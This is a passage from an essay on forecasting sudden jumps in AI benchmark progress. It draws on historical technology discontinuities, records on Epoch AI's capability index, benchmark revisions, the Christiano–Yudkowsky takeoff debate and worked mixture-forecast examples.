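A rough calculation for the atomic bomb gives a similar answer to the one in the table. Over about a thousand years, the power of explosives doubled twice, from half that of TNT to twice it. The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, which is another 11 doublings. At one doubling every 500 years, that increase would have taken about 5,600 years. If the earlier trend had been linear instead, it would have taken about three million years.

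The record temperature for superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance, had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year. The 1987 material raised the record by nearly 60 kelvin, and it then rose by 5.7 kelvin a year. In 14 of the 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply, at least one change coincided with a jump. A forecaster who sees a jump should therefore consider faster progress afterwards more likely, although the researchers made this comparison quickly and didn't test it further.

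Several of the jumps also depended on a threshold. Planes had been getting faster since 1903, but for years none could fly the 1,600 miles or so needed to cross the Atlantic. When one could, the record for crossing the Atlantic reflected sixteen years of progress at once. The choice of measure also mattered for the telegraph, whose jump of two thousand years exists only for short messages. The first cable took 16 hours to carry 98 words, so a ship was still faster for any message longer than about 1,400 words.

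AI Impacts calls its results a loose upper bound on how often jumps occur in similar trends, because it looked at trends where it expected to find jumps. But it followed some trends for only a short period and may have missed jumps outside that period, which would make its results too low.

The rate of jumps depends on how they are counted. About 32% of the trends had at least one clear jump of a century or more, and each trend averaged 0.001 such jumps a year, or one every thousand years. But 1.4% of new data points were jumps of this kind, which implies a much higher annual rate for AI, where records come quickly. According to The Decoder, the median model stays at the top of Epoch AI's index for about seven weeks, so there are roughly seven records a year. If each has a 1.4% chance of being a jump, the total is about 10% a year, a hundred times the average annual rate per trend.

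Neither rate transfers easily to AI. The annual rate includes long periods when few people were trying to improve anything, and the rate per data point comes from trends whose records were often decades apart. If an AI company releases a slightly better model every two months, each release is less likely to be a jump.

The frequency of jumps also depends on what is measured. AI Impacts found 73 jumps of ten years or more in 16 trends for product features such as ship size, which are usually not the product's main purpose. It found only two, both of less than a century, in six trends that came closer to measuring a product's purpose. Jumps may be rarer where more people work directly on the thing measured. This would suggest a lower rate for the AI benchmarks that companies compete on, but six trends are too few to rely on.

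### Fifty technologies from a list

The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the bias in AI Impacts' sample by taking 50 technologies from Wikipedia's list of histories of technology, which was not compiled with jumps in mind. He judged, mostly from the Wikipedia articles, whether each technology had ever made sudden progress. He answered yes for 19, maybe for 13 and probably not for 18. He rated 12 of the jumps as big, including those in printing, aviation and radar, which gives a base rate of 12 in 50, or 24%.

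Sempere guessed that a third of his big jumps would meet AI Impacts' standard for a large, clear one. That would be 4 of the 50 technologies, or 8%, which he rounded to 10%. Leaving out printing, the technologies with a big jump took an average of 88 years to reach it, counting from 1750 or the technology's beginning, whichever was later. He took this as a chance of about 1% a year. Multiplying 10% by 1% gives a 0.1% chance a year for a technology picked at random, the same as AI Impacts' average for its trends.

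That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 10% and the 1% are both rough judgements and AI Impacts' figure was supposed to be too high for an ordinary trend. Sempere also noted that someone interested in sudden progress might identify too many cases of it, and suggested pooling several people's judgements.

A critic of this line of research objected that almost anything looks continuous in hindsight if a researcher searches enough archives and tries enough measures. The critic would instead ask whether the change came too fast for other people to respond. Sempere answered that he wasn't explaining jumps away. Radar improved in many small steps during the Second World War, but he still counted it as a jump, partly because it caught German submarine crews unprepared. He added that if he had wrongly explained some jumps away, the true rate would be above 24%.

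Someone from AI Impacts objected in more detail. The group had investigated eight of Sempere's fields and found large, clear jumps in three, but most of these fields are broad. Robotics, for example, contains many separate technologies, so it could easily include one jump even if jumps are very rare in any single technology. Sempere replied that the rate of big jumps was 24% in both the broad and narrow fields on his list, although medium-sized jumps were more common in the broad ones. He also noted that eight cases are too few to distinguish between plausible rates.

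I find the point about broad fields persuasive for benchmarks, even though Sempere's data don't confirm it. Forecasters can use the rate of jumps in a broad field for questions about AI as a whole, but they need the rate in a narrow field for questions about one benchmark.

Another critic accepted a 24% chance that a field has a big jump at some point in its history, but noted that the chance at any particular moment could be much smaller. He also doubted several of the twelve cases. Petroleum use took off around 1850, but a rapid switch to a better product isn't the same as a sudden improvement in what people can do. The transistor design Sempere counted was at first slower and less reliable than its rival, and when it appeared, computing power per dollar kept improving at about the old rate.

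Sempere guessed a 30% chance that AI would ever have a large, clear jump and, if it does, a 2% chance of one each year. Multiplied, these give 0.6% a year. He said that he hadn't reached these numbers in a principled way and might change them substantially with more thought.

### Counting records on Epoch AI's index

The ECI allows a small count within AI. In Epoch AI's data up to 1 September 2026, Claude 3.5 Sonnet held the record in June 2024 with 130.00 points. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, raised it to 136.64 in September, 84 days later. At the earlier rate of about 8 points a year, the size of the jump is

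$$\frac{136.64-130.00}{8}-\frac{84}{365}\approx 0.83-0.23=0.60\text{ years}.$$

At the later rate of about 15 points a year, o1-mini was only 0.21 years early. The uncertainty in its score matters almost as much as the choice of rate. The score's 90% interval runs from 132.97 to 138.02, so even at 8 points a year the model could have been two to nine months early.

o1-mini fell far short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, although many people saw the first reasoning models as a leap. At 8 points a year, a ten-year jump would require a gain of more than 80 points at once. If the whole 36-point rise from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 had happened at once, it would have been a jump of four and a half years.

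Seventeen models set a new record on the index between those two releases. Only o1-mini and o1 raised the record by more than four points, and the next largest gain was 3.2 points. Measured against the trend of 14 points a year in Epoch AI's newer estimate, no record after o1 came more than two months early. The index therefore had one episode of unusually large gains in a little over three years.

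This episode seems to have included both a jump and a trend break. Epoch AI tested several curves on data left out of the fit, and two separate straight lines did best for three of its four capability measures. On the ECI, the line for reasoning models is at 137.3 on the day o1-mini came out, and the line for other models is at about 132.6. That 4.7-point gap is about nine months of progress at the old rate, which Epoch AI now puts at 6 points a year. The lines also use later models, so nobody could have drawn them at the time.

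The count also leaves out what may have been the largest jump, GPT-4, because it is the first leading model in this version of the data and there is no earlier trend to compare it with. GPT-4 scored 126.19, while the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, from OpenAI's previous generation, scored 112.95. At 6 to 8 points a year, that difference is about two years of progress.

One episode in just over three years is very weak evidence about frequency. If such episodes occur independently at a steady rate of λ a year, the chance of at least one in a year is

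$$1-e^{-\lambda}.$$

One jump in 3.24 years gives a rate of λ ≈ 0.31 per year, or a 27% chance of at least one jump in a year. The 95% interval for that chance is about 1% to 82%.

### Years, points or standard deviations?

Measuring a jump in years of earlier progress is most misleading when that progress was slow. If a score rises by half a point a year and then gains five points, the jump counts as almost ten years of progress, although people may notice no practical difference.

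ECI points avoid this problem but have no natural meaning. Epoch AI's *Methodology* fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. The effect of one point on a benchmark score depends on how steeply that benchmark's scores rise with capability. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 13 points on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and about 35 on WeirdML, which tests models on unusual machine-learning problems.

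Suppose a model gains 6.64 points, as o1-mini did, and the midpoint of that gain matches each benchmark's difficulty. Its expected score would rise from 33% to 67% on ARC-AGI but only from 43% to 57% on WeirdML. The same gain in capability would make headlines on ARC-AGI but probably not on WeirdML.

For the same reason, a forecaster can easily mistake ordinary progress through the steep middle of a benchmark's S-curve for a sudden change in AI. At 14 points a year, the leading model's score would rise from 20% to 80% in about eleven months on ARC-AGI and in two and a half years on WeirdML. This fits Epoch AI's observation that benchmarks tend to become too easy within one to three years.

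Standard deviations measure how surprising a result is, given how much earlier results scattered around the trend. On Epoch AI's line for non-reasoning models, o1-mini was about 1.3 standard deviations above the trend, inside the 90% prediction interval. Three months later, o1 was about 2.8 above it and well outside the interval. By this measure o1 was the larger jump, because it built on o1-mini's gain and the comparison is with the trend line. AI Impacts' method measures jumps in years and compares each model with the previous record, so it ranks o1-mini's jump as larger.

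Measuring a jump against the scatter around the trend suits forecasting best, because a forecaster who allows for jumps is estimating how often results will fall outside the usual range. But this requires enough earlier results to estimate the scatter, and a new benchmark has none. It also makes small departures from very smooth trends look large.

Jumps can also be measured by how long competitors take to catch up. In Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year and o1 for a little over three months, the second-longest lead. This supports the impression that GPT-4 was the bigger jump. However, competition has increased since GPT-4, so an equally large jump might now produce a much shorter lead. The length of a lead is also unknown until it ends, so this measure can't be used to decide whether a jump has just occurred.

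### When the score moves and the model doesn't

Changing a test can move scores more than most new models do. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, revised its index twice within a week in September 2026. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* gives the scores of two leading models before and after each revision.

| Version of the index | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
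| 4.1.1 | 66 | 61 |
| 4.2, four days later | 57 | 55 |
| 4.3, three days after that | 53 | 53 |

Neither model had changed. The company had removed a test that had become too easy, added harder ones and given more weight to questions it keeps secret. Anyone who joined the three versions into one series would wrongly conclude that capability had collapsed, and would then underestimate how far the next model had advanced.

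The software around a model can matter just as much. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard set-up, according to ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). On the same day it scored 99.9% with a set-up that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. A forecast of 65% would have been off by about 2 points or about 35, depending on which result settled the question.

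Epoch AI has also switched to a new statistical model for the ECI, listed in its *Our latest work* on 4 November 2026. The website Globaia, which displays Epoch AI's data, now gives GPT-4 a score of 122, about four points lower than in the September data. If the new model caused the difference, progress between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about twice as fast as the September data implied, so a later gain of the same number of points would equal fewer years of progress at that rate.

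Globaia puts the current record at 174. That is near the top of the 90% interval that Epoch AI's September trend implied for mid-November, but the change of method makes the comparison unreliable.

Even on a fixed test, the size of a jump depends on whose results are in the series. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's models rose from below 10% on FrontierMath's hardest tier in early 2026 to 88% in June. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April, had already reached about 75%, so Anthropic's gain of nearly 80 points raised the industry's best score by only 13. Part of Anthropic's gain may also come from Epoch AI correcting the problems in June.

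Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, looks like a better example of a jump confined to one skill. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that the model scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test of controlling a simulated two-armed robot, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.2 improved on its predecessor by about 14 points on a software benchmark.

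Journal du Net's *Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2* compares the new model with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on ten benchmarks. The median gain was about 9 points, and the gain on RoboDojo was 25.5 points. Anthropic chose which results to publish, so one unusual gain in ten can't be treated as a base rate. The new model beat "most" of the systems built specifically to control robots, so a specialised system may already have scored higher. In that case, the jump was only among general-purpose models, not in the best score by any AI.

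### A base rate for one benchmark

The chance of a jump in a given year ranges from near zero to more than 50%, depending on how a jump is defined. The examples below come from different kinds of series, so they show only roughly how much the definition matters.

| What counts as a jump | Evidence | Chance in one year |
|---|---|---|
| A century of progress at once, from a clear trend | AI Impacts' average and Sempere's estimate | about 0.1% |
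| The same, adjusted for AI | Sempere's guess | about 0.6% |
| At least four years of progress at once | One case in 34 years of computer chess | about 3% |
| About six months of progress at once | One episode on the ECI since GPT-4 | about 27% |
| A gain of 35 percentage points during the year | Three of the four percentage-scored benchmarks in the AI Digest survey for 2025 | about 75% |

The last definition is poor because a benchmark whose scores are rising quickly can gain 35 points while staying on trend. The first two are too strict to be useful, since no benchmark lasts long enough to show what a century of normal progress would look like. For most plans, a lead of about six months over the benchmark's trend is a more sensible threshold.

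With that threshold, a forecaster could defend a figure from about 10% to 40% a year for a single benchmark, or between one jump every ten years and one every two. She might go below the ECI's 27% because the first reasoning models were an unusually important change that may not recur soon. She might go above it because the index averages many tests, so a sudden gain in one skill, such as controlling robots, barely moves it. These limits are a judgement, and the ECI data alone are consistent with a much wider range.

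The figure applies only to a benchmark chosen in advance. If ten benchmarks each have a 10% chance of a jump in a given year, and the jumps are independent, the chance of at least one jump is 65%. Scores on real benchmarks tend to move together, so the true chance would be lower, but someone who watches ten benchmarks and reports the most dramatic result will still find jumps far more often than someone who picks one beforehand.

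## Should a forecaster depart from the trend?

A 10% to 40% chance of a sudden jump each year is too large to ignore, but a forecaster can't simply add it to the trend, because the trend may already reflect past jumps. Researchers disagree about whether she should depart from the trend at all, partly because some are thinking of next year's score on a familiar benchmark and others of what AI will be able to do in a decade.

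### Tasks that AI can't do yet

In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) argues that extrapolation is often reliable for tasks AI already does at some minimal level, but fails for tasks it does very badly or not at all. He expects most of AI's future economic value to come from tasks it can't do yet, so he thinks people who only extrapolate will badly underestimate progress.

His best evidence is a table from 2016 in which the AI researcher Andrew Ng listed what AI could do. The table omits answering questions, understanding text, generating images, programming and mathematics, which were the most prominent abilities of AI systems by 2025. Similarly, in a 2013 study of which jobs computers could take over, Frey and Osborne wrote that computers could do only what a programmer could specify in rules. Language models now do many tasks for which nobody has written the rules.

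Most of these mistakes were about which kinds of task AI would learn, and didn't come from extending a curve through test scores, as METR and Epoch AI do. Erdil also doesn't list failures of the method he prefers, reasoning from the human brain. His best-known example of that method is Ray Kurzweil's 1999 prediction of human-level AI in 2029, which can't be judged yet.

A curve contains almost no information when scores are near zero. If every model scores zero on a benchmark, Epoch AI's formula fits the data equally well with any sufficiently high difficulty, so nobody can tell from the curve whether success is one year away or ten.

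For such tasks, Erdil starts from what the brain needs. He puts its computing speed at about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A 30-year-old has lived for about a billion seconds, so 30 years of learning takes about 10²⁴ operations. Companies have been training models with more than that since about 2023. He thinks developers can also match the brain's running speed and its supply of training data on most tasks, but they still lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's.

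Evolution found that algorithm, and Erdil estimates from the laws of thermodynamics that its search took much less than 10⁴⁵ operations. People had used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ operations on AI by 2025. He assumes that the total needed to find an equally good algorithm is equally likely to fall in each tenfold step between the amount already used and 10⁴⁵. If the total grows a thousandfold by the end of the decade, which is three such steps, the chance of success is

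$$\frac{3}{45-30}=20\%.$$

He halves this to allow for errors in the model, which leaves a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He thinks the true figure is significantly higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation.

The result is not very sensitive to the numbers he chose.

| Operations used by 2025 | Upper limit | Growth by 2030 | Chance before halving |
|---|---|---|---|
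| 10³⁰ | 10⁴⁵ | 1,000-fold | 20% |
| 10²⁶ | 10⁴⁵ | 1,000-fold | 16% |
| 10³⁰ | 10⁴⁰ | 1,000-fold | 30% |
| 10³⁰ | 10⁴⁵ | 100-fold | 13% |

The assumption that every tenfold increase in computation is equally promising matters more, and there is little evidence for it. Researchers don't search as blindly as evolution did, so they may need far less computation than the upper limit, which would raise the chance. However, Erdil seems to count all computation spent on AI as part of the search, although companies use much of it to train and run models of a known design. Counting only the part that tests new ideas wouldn't change the result if that part grew as fast as the total. Still, nobody knows whether better algorithms arrive in proportion to tenfold increases in computation. Halving the answer to allow for model error is also a rough guess.

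Even if the 10% estimate is right, it amounts to about a 2% chance per year of one enormous event. It gives no probability for a six-month jump on a particular benchmark, so it can't replace a trend forecast for next year.

Erdil's method has done better at predicting which tasks AI would learn first. He reasoned that evolution had given people very efficient algorithms for seeing and moving, but not for doing science, so AI should match people at scientific reasoning earlier than many economists expected. The mathematical proofs of 2026 fit that prediction. But o1 and o3 had already made large gains in mathematics by the time he published it in March 2025, so someone extending recent scores could have predicted the same.

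### Christiano against Yudkowsky

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagree about whether AI will reach and pass human level gradually. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) argues that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the real thing, so somebody will build the worse version first. A slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would still transform the economy. Christiano therefore predicts that world output, which now doubles about every 25 years, will double over a four-year period before it first doubles over a one-year period.

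Yudkowsky replies that smooth underlying progress can still look abrupt in the things people care about. Earlier planes didn't fly, so the Wright brothers' plane was more than a slight improvement in flight. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), the writer Scott Alexander illustrates the point with an AI whose IQ triples every year. When its IQ goes from 5 to 15, researchers publish a minor paper, but when it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely.

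Yudkowsky's main example is human evolution. Chimpanzee brains have about four times as many neurons as rhesus monkey brains, and human brains have about four times as many again. The first increase changed little, but the second led to language, mathematics and spaceships. Christiano answers that evolution wasn't selecting for technology or science, so easy improvements in those abilities could go unused for millions of years. AI companies, however, are trying to make their systems useful, so if a simple change made a product ten times better, one of them would probably have made it already.

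AI Impacts gives an economic version of this answer. Suppose a gun becomes a hundred times more valuable once its bullets exceed 500 metres a second. Manufacturers will then spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so the first such gun will be very expensive. Speed may therefore jump without a jump in value for money. Nuclear weapons fit this pattern, because they were a huge leap in explosive power per unit of weight but not obviously in cost-effectiveness. This argument gives forecasters little reason to rule out jumps in benchmark scores, since a score is closer to bullet speed than to value for money.

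Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagree about AI that improves itself. Yudkowsky compares it to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each generation of neutrons is *k* times as large as the last. After 10,000 generations, a reaction with *k* = 0.999 has shrunk to about one part in 22,000, while one with *k* = 1.001 has grown about 22,000-fold. Christiano replies that AI will be mediocre at improving AI before it is great at it. Yudkowsky accepts this but thinks the mediocre version might come only a month earlier. Alexander doubts that the comparison works, because nothing in AI research corresponds to the loss of neutrons. Any AI that can keep improving itself will eventually make substantial progress, and the dispute is about how long each improvement takes.

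The evidence since then favours Christiano on this point. AI has been speeding up research for some time without taking it over. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, which looks much more like the effect of an AI that is mediocre at improving AI than of one that is great at it. The two also gave different odds on the mathematical olympiad, but no single question can do much to settle the dispute, because their wider theories predict nearly the same world until very late.

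Christiano describes AI as a further step in growth that has been accelerating for a long time, and he expects the rate to keep rising. His case is often taken as support for extending the trend, but someone who agrees with him should forecast above a straight line over several years, without a sudden leap. He also gave a fast takeoff a chance of about one in three, and forecasters on Metaculus gave his prediction about output a 69% chance. Given either figure, a forecaster should make some allowance for a sudden jump.

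AI Impacts made the most systematic case against expecting a discontinuity. By March 2018 it had reviewed eleven arguments that progress would be abrupt near human-level AI, and found none convincing. One argument is that intelligence may depend on a single simple algorithm that somebody will suddenly find, and another is that developers could copy the first human-level system thousands of times almost for free. AI Impacts usually replies that the same argument would apply to many other technologies, where large discontinuities are rare. People have invented many simple things, and anyone can copy software, but a new audio player, for example, is usually only slightly better than the one it replaces.

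AI Impacts considers the question open and lists what would change its mind. It would take the feedback loop from AI research more seriously if quantitative models showed very fast growth. It would also expect more discontinuities if recent AI progress included a substantial one on a measure that people had worked hard to improve. METR's study is a step towards the first condition. The second has not been met, because the reasoning models of 2024 were only months ahead of the trend and AI Impacts requires a jump of ten years. Because of that threshold, its review provides little evidence about six-month jumps, and a forecaster could agree with all of it and still expect them fairly often.

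### When AI does some of the research

A capability trend shows progress per year, but the passing of time doesn't cause the progress. Yudkowsky makes this point using the version of Moore's law in which the number of transistors on a chip doubles every year and a half. He asks whether a doubling would still take that long if the chips were designed by minds a million times faster than ours. If thinking speed were the only limit, each doubling would take 47 seconds.

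Physical experiments and chip factories would of course impose other limits. Good ideas also get harder to find. Alexander mentions research showing that many sciences make discoveries at a constant rate even though the number of researchers grows exponentially. A simple model that fits this pattern is

$$C=a\ln E,$$

where *C* is capability, *E* is all the research effort so far, and *a* is a constant. When effort grows exponentially, capability rises in a straight line.

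Suppose effort quadruples every year and capability rises by 14 points a year, which is Epoch AI's recent estimate for its index. Suppose AI then doubles the research done each month, and its contribution stays at that level. Progress first rises to 28 points a year but slows to 16 within a year, because each further gain takes more effort than the last. The lasting benefit is only 7 points, or half a year of normal progress. To keep progress at 28 points a year, AI would have to multiply effort by a further factor of four every year.

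The assumption about returns to effort could easily be wrong, and Yudkowsky would say that smarter researchers don't face the same diminishing returns. But the argument from AI-assisted research is incomplete on its own, because in the model a one-off improvement in productivity produces only something like a jump, while a lasting trend break requires AI's contribution to keep growing. A forecaster who departs from the trend for this reason should say which she expects, since the two forecasts soon diverge.

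### Counting a breakthrough twice

Past breakthroughs helped to produce the trend, so a forecaster who extends it and then adds a chance of new breakthroughs may count them twice. In a discussion that Alexander reports, the data analyst Matthew Barnett observed that the GPT models mostly continued an existing trend on a standard test of how well models predict text, even though people remember GPT-3 as a shock.

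The record on Epoch AI's index shows how large the error can be. It rose by about 36 points in the 3.24 years from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5, an average of 11 points a year. The first reasoning models contributed about 9 of those points beyond what the earlier rate of 8 points a year would have produced. If a forecaster extends the average of 11 and adds a jump of 9 points at the past rate of 0.31 a year, she expects

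$$11+0.31\times 9\approx 14\text{ points a year},$$

which is almost 3 more than the index actually gained. To avoid this, she has to take the jump out of the trend first. Without it, progress averaged a little over 8 points a year, and adding the chance of another jump brings the expected gain back to 11.

The objection is therefore a good reason for the forecaster to subtract past jumps from the trend, but not to drop her allowance for future ones. Her average forecast then matches the trend, but she expects slightly less progress than the trend in most years and much more in a few. This lowers her median forecast, which may surprise people who think of the allowance as a form of optimism.

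How much a forecaster should add to a trend for the chance of a sudden jump depends on the period she used to fit it. A trend fitted to models from 2025 onwards doesn't include the arrival of reasoning models, so adding the chance of a similar event wouldn't count anything twice. A trend fitted to METR's whole series since 2019 already includes several changes in AI methods, so she should add little or nothing to it.

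The writer Gwern Branwen replied to Barnett that a trend doesn't cause progress. He described progress as a series of S-curves, as Ge and colleagues later did, and the trend stops if no new method arrives. GPT-3 was important news because it showed that the trend would continue. He also noted that nobody could have used the trend to tell at what level language models would become useful. A forecaster can be right about the smooth measure and still not know when an important ability will appear.

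### Progress could also slow down

If the next method might not arrive, a forecaster who adds probability only above the trend is ignoring the chance that progress falls below it. METR itself says that companies may be able to keep scaling up reinforcement learning for not much more than another year. A trend can end this way, as it did for flight speed records. They rose through several generations of engine until planes reached about 3,500 kilometres an hour, then stopped because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation.

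Slowdowns are hard to time, though. Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) collects failed forecasts that exponential growth was about to level off. The United Nations repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would stabilise, but they kept falling. Energy forecasters expected the growth of solar power to level off year after year, and it didn't. His favourite case is the S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's data, which the next model overshot. Because Alexander picked these examples for their failure, they can't be used to estimate how often such forecasts are wrong. They do show that knowing a trend must end someday is little help in predicting when.

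For a trend that nobody understands, he suggests assuming that it is as likely as not to last as long again as it already has. If a trend has lasted *t* years, the chance that it changes within the next *s* years is

$$\frac{s}{t+s}.$$

He dates the current era of AI from 2019, so the trend was seven years old when he wrote, and the chance that it changes within two years is 2/9 (22%). This estimate also depends heavily on the starting date. If the relevant trend is the faster one that began with reasoning models in 2024, it was only about two years old, and the chance is about 50%.

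Alexander uses the rule to argue against people who expect AI progress to stop soon. But the rule gives only the chance that a trend will change, not the direction, so it supports allowing for faster progress as much as for slower progress. It also assumes that the forecaster knows nothing else about the trend. A forecaster who knows how much computing power companies have ordered, or how much of the research AI is doing, should use that knowledge instead.

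### Preparing for a jump without predicting one

The harm that could come from missing a jump is a good reason to prepare for one, but it isn't evidence that a jump is more likely. Some people would still raise the probability because the harm could be so great. If governments are unprepared for AI that can suddenly carry out cyberattacks, for example, the damage could be far greater than the harm from a false alarm.

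Suppose that preparing costs *c* and would prevent a loss of *L* if a jump came. Preparing is worthwhile on average when the probability *p* of a jump satisfies

$$p>\frac{c}{L}.$$

The stakes affect how likely a jump must be before preparing makes sense, not how likely the jump is. If the loss is fifty times the cost of preparing, preparing makes sense at any probability above 2%, so a forecaster who believes 10% can report that and give the government enough reason to act. If she says 40% to make sure it listens, she misleads everyone else who uses the forecast. For example, a company might be deciding whether to cancel a software contract that a jump would make obsolete, where the possible saving is only three times the cost of cancelling. It should cancel only if the probability is above 33%, so the inflated forecast would lead it to cancel a contract it should keep.

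Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) defend the same division of labour in *False Dichotomy Alert*, a reply to Nassim Taleb and colleagues, who had called the superforecaster research Philip Tetlock led useless for extreme risks. Under this division, forecasters estimate probabilities as accurately as they can, and policymakers decide how high a probability has to be before they sound an alarm. The paper illustrates this choice with two hypothetical forecasters whose skill roughly matches results from real tournaments.

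| Share of real events that trigger the alarm | False alarms, superforecaster | False alarms, ordinary forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 31% |
| 84% | 50% | 67% |
| 99% | 90% | 96% |

If a jump comes in one quarter out of twenty, a policymaker who relies on the superforecaster and wants to catch 99% of jumps will raise a false alarm in about 17 of the 19 quarters without a jump. A policymaker who is content to catch half the jumps will raise one in three of those quarters. Moving down the table only changes the balance between missed jumps and false alarms. Reducing false alarms without missing more jumps requires greater forecasting skill.

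Taleb's side replies that with extreme risks, a few enormous events can do most of the damage, so the probability that something happens matters less than how bad it could get. A 10% chance of a jump could mean a 10% chance of being six months ahead of the trend, or it could include a small chance of being ten years ahead. Tetlock and colleagues agree that forecasters should give full probability distributions for such risks and be graded with harsher scores, such as the log score. They also concede that training and selecting forecasters probably helps less as events get rarer. Their successes came from questions to which experts had assigned probabilities between 10% and 90%. The probability of a six-month jump within a year falls in that range, but the probability of a leap of a century does not.

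They point out in turn that nobody can avoid estimating probabilities. If we had no way to dismiss far-fetched stories, anyone who could imagine a disaster could block any technology, including the Large Hadron Collider. Small probabilities can also matter. In their example, warning signs in late 2019 raise an American president's estimate of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%. If the loss from a pandemic was fifty times the cost of preparing, he should have prepared at any probability above 2%. He might also have been more likely to act if the people briefing him had a proven record, which they would lose by exaggerating.

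### When to depart

A forecaster looking one year ahead should worry mainly about jumps, and one looking five years ahead should worry mainly about trend breaks, which are lasting changes in the rate of progress. At the past rate of jumps on Epoch AI's index, the chance of one like the jump from reasoning models is only about 7% in a quarter, so the trend is a good guide to the median over that period. Over a year the chance is about 27%, and a jump of 9 points would be large next to a normal gain of 14. Over five years at least one jump is likely, but 9 points is small next to a normal gain of 70. A trend break is the greater danger over that span, because a difference of 7 points a year adds up to 35.

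Extending the curve is hard to beat when models have scored between about 20% and 80% on a benchmark for several releases. Erdil's advice applies when scores are near zero. The forecaster then has to look at partial progress, related tasks and what people achieve with similar resources, and her forecast should cover a much wider range than any curve suggests.

A forecaster should also ask whether the cause of the trend is changing. If companies keep adding computing power and finding new methods at about the usual rate, the double-counting objection is strong and she has little reason to move far from the trend. She should put more probability above the trend if AI's contribution to research is still growing, and more below it if companies can no longer scale up the training that produced the recent gains and no new method has appeared.

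## How can the chance of a jump be built into a forecast?

A forecaster can account for a possible jump with a mixture forecast. She keeps her trend forecast, writes a separate forecast for a year with a jump, and weights the two by how likely a jump is. The weight determines how much probability she adds above the trend, and the jump forecast determines how far up it goes. If she raised her central estimate instead, it would be too high in every year without a jump, which is most years.

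### Mixing a trend with a jump

Suppose the trend alone implies that the best score on Epoch AI's index will rise next year by an amount that follows a normal distribution, with a mean of 15 points and a standard deviation of 3. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance of a jump year, in which the gain has a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 6. (These numbers are illustrative, though 15 is close to the recent rate.) The probability that the gain is at most *x* is then

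$$F(x)=0.9\,\Phi\left(\frac{x-15}{3}\right)+0.1\,\Phi\left(\frac{x-30}{6}\right),$$

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*.

In a normal year, a gain of 25 points is 3.33 standard deviations above the mean, so the chance of exceeding it is about 0.04%. In a jump year, 25 is below the mean, and the chance of exceeding it is about 80%. The weighted total is

$$0.9\times 0.0004+0.1\times 0.80\approx 8\%.$$

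Allowing for a jump makes such a gain nearly 200 times as likely as it is under the trend alone, but raises the median only from 15 to 15.4. The 95th percentile rises from 19.9 to 30, because almost all of the 90% probability given to normal years lies below 30, as does half of the 10% given to jump years.

| Forecast | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | Chance of more than 25 | Chance of less than 8 |
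|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend alone | 10.1 | 15.0 | 19.9 | 0.04% | 1% |
| Trend and jump | 10.2 | 15.4 | 30.0 | 8% | 1% |
| One wider normal distribution | 3.3 | 15.0 | 26.7 | 8% | 16% |
| Trend, jump and slowdown | 5.0 | 15.0 | 30.0 | 8% | 9% |

She could also get the 8% by widening her original distribution, but she would have to raise the standard deviation from 3 to about 7.1. That would make very low outcomes more likely as well as very high ones. Her forecast would then include a 16% chance that progress is slower than the rate before 2024, although she only believed that it might jump.

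If she does think progress might slow, she can add that separately. The last row takes ten percentage points from the normal year and gives them to a slow year with a mean gain of 5 and a standard deviation of 3:

$$F(x)=0.8\,\Phi\left(\frac{x-15}{3}\right)+0.1\,\Phi\left(\frac{x-30}{6}\right)+0.1\,\Phi\left(\frac{x-5}{3}\right).$$

The median returns to 15, the same as for the trend alone.

Alexander's rule for how long a trend lasts gives a rough weight for the slow year. It puts the chance of a change within one year between 1/8 and 1/3, depending on the starting date. Splitting this equally between faster and slower progress gives a slowdown a chance of about 6% to 17%. To estimate how slow that year would be, a forecaster could use a model such as the one by Ge and colleagues, in which growth fades unless a new breakthrough arrives. Their fit is weak evidence that a slowdown is due,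 though, because it depends heavily on the choice of error measure.

She can also use the mixture to interpret a result after it arrives, by comparing how well each part predicted it. If the gain is 20 points, the chance that it was a jump year is 5%. At 22.5 points the chance is 37%, and at 25 it is 91%.

### Choosing the weight and the size

Past jumps suggested a yearly chance of about 10% to 40% for a six-month lead on a single benchmark. The jump in this example adds 15 points, or a full year of progress, so a chance near the bottom of that range fits better. This jump is larger than the gain from the first reasoning models in 2024, which added about 9 points beyond the old trend, and slightly larger than the 13-point gap between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. A forecaster who expects the next jump to resemble the 2024 one should use a mean of 24 instead of 30.

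| Chance of a jump year | Mean gain in a jump year | Median | 95th percentile | Chance of more than 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30 | 15.2 | 22.6 | 4% |
| 10% | 30 | 15.4 | 30.0 | 8% |
| 20% | 30 | 15.9 | 34.0 | 16% |
| 10% | 24 | 15.4 | 24.2 | 4% |
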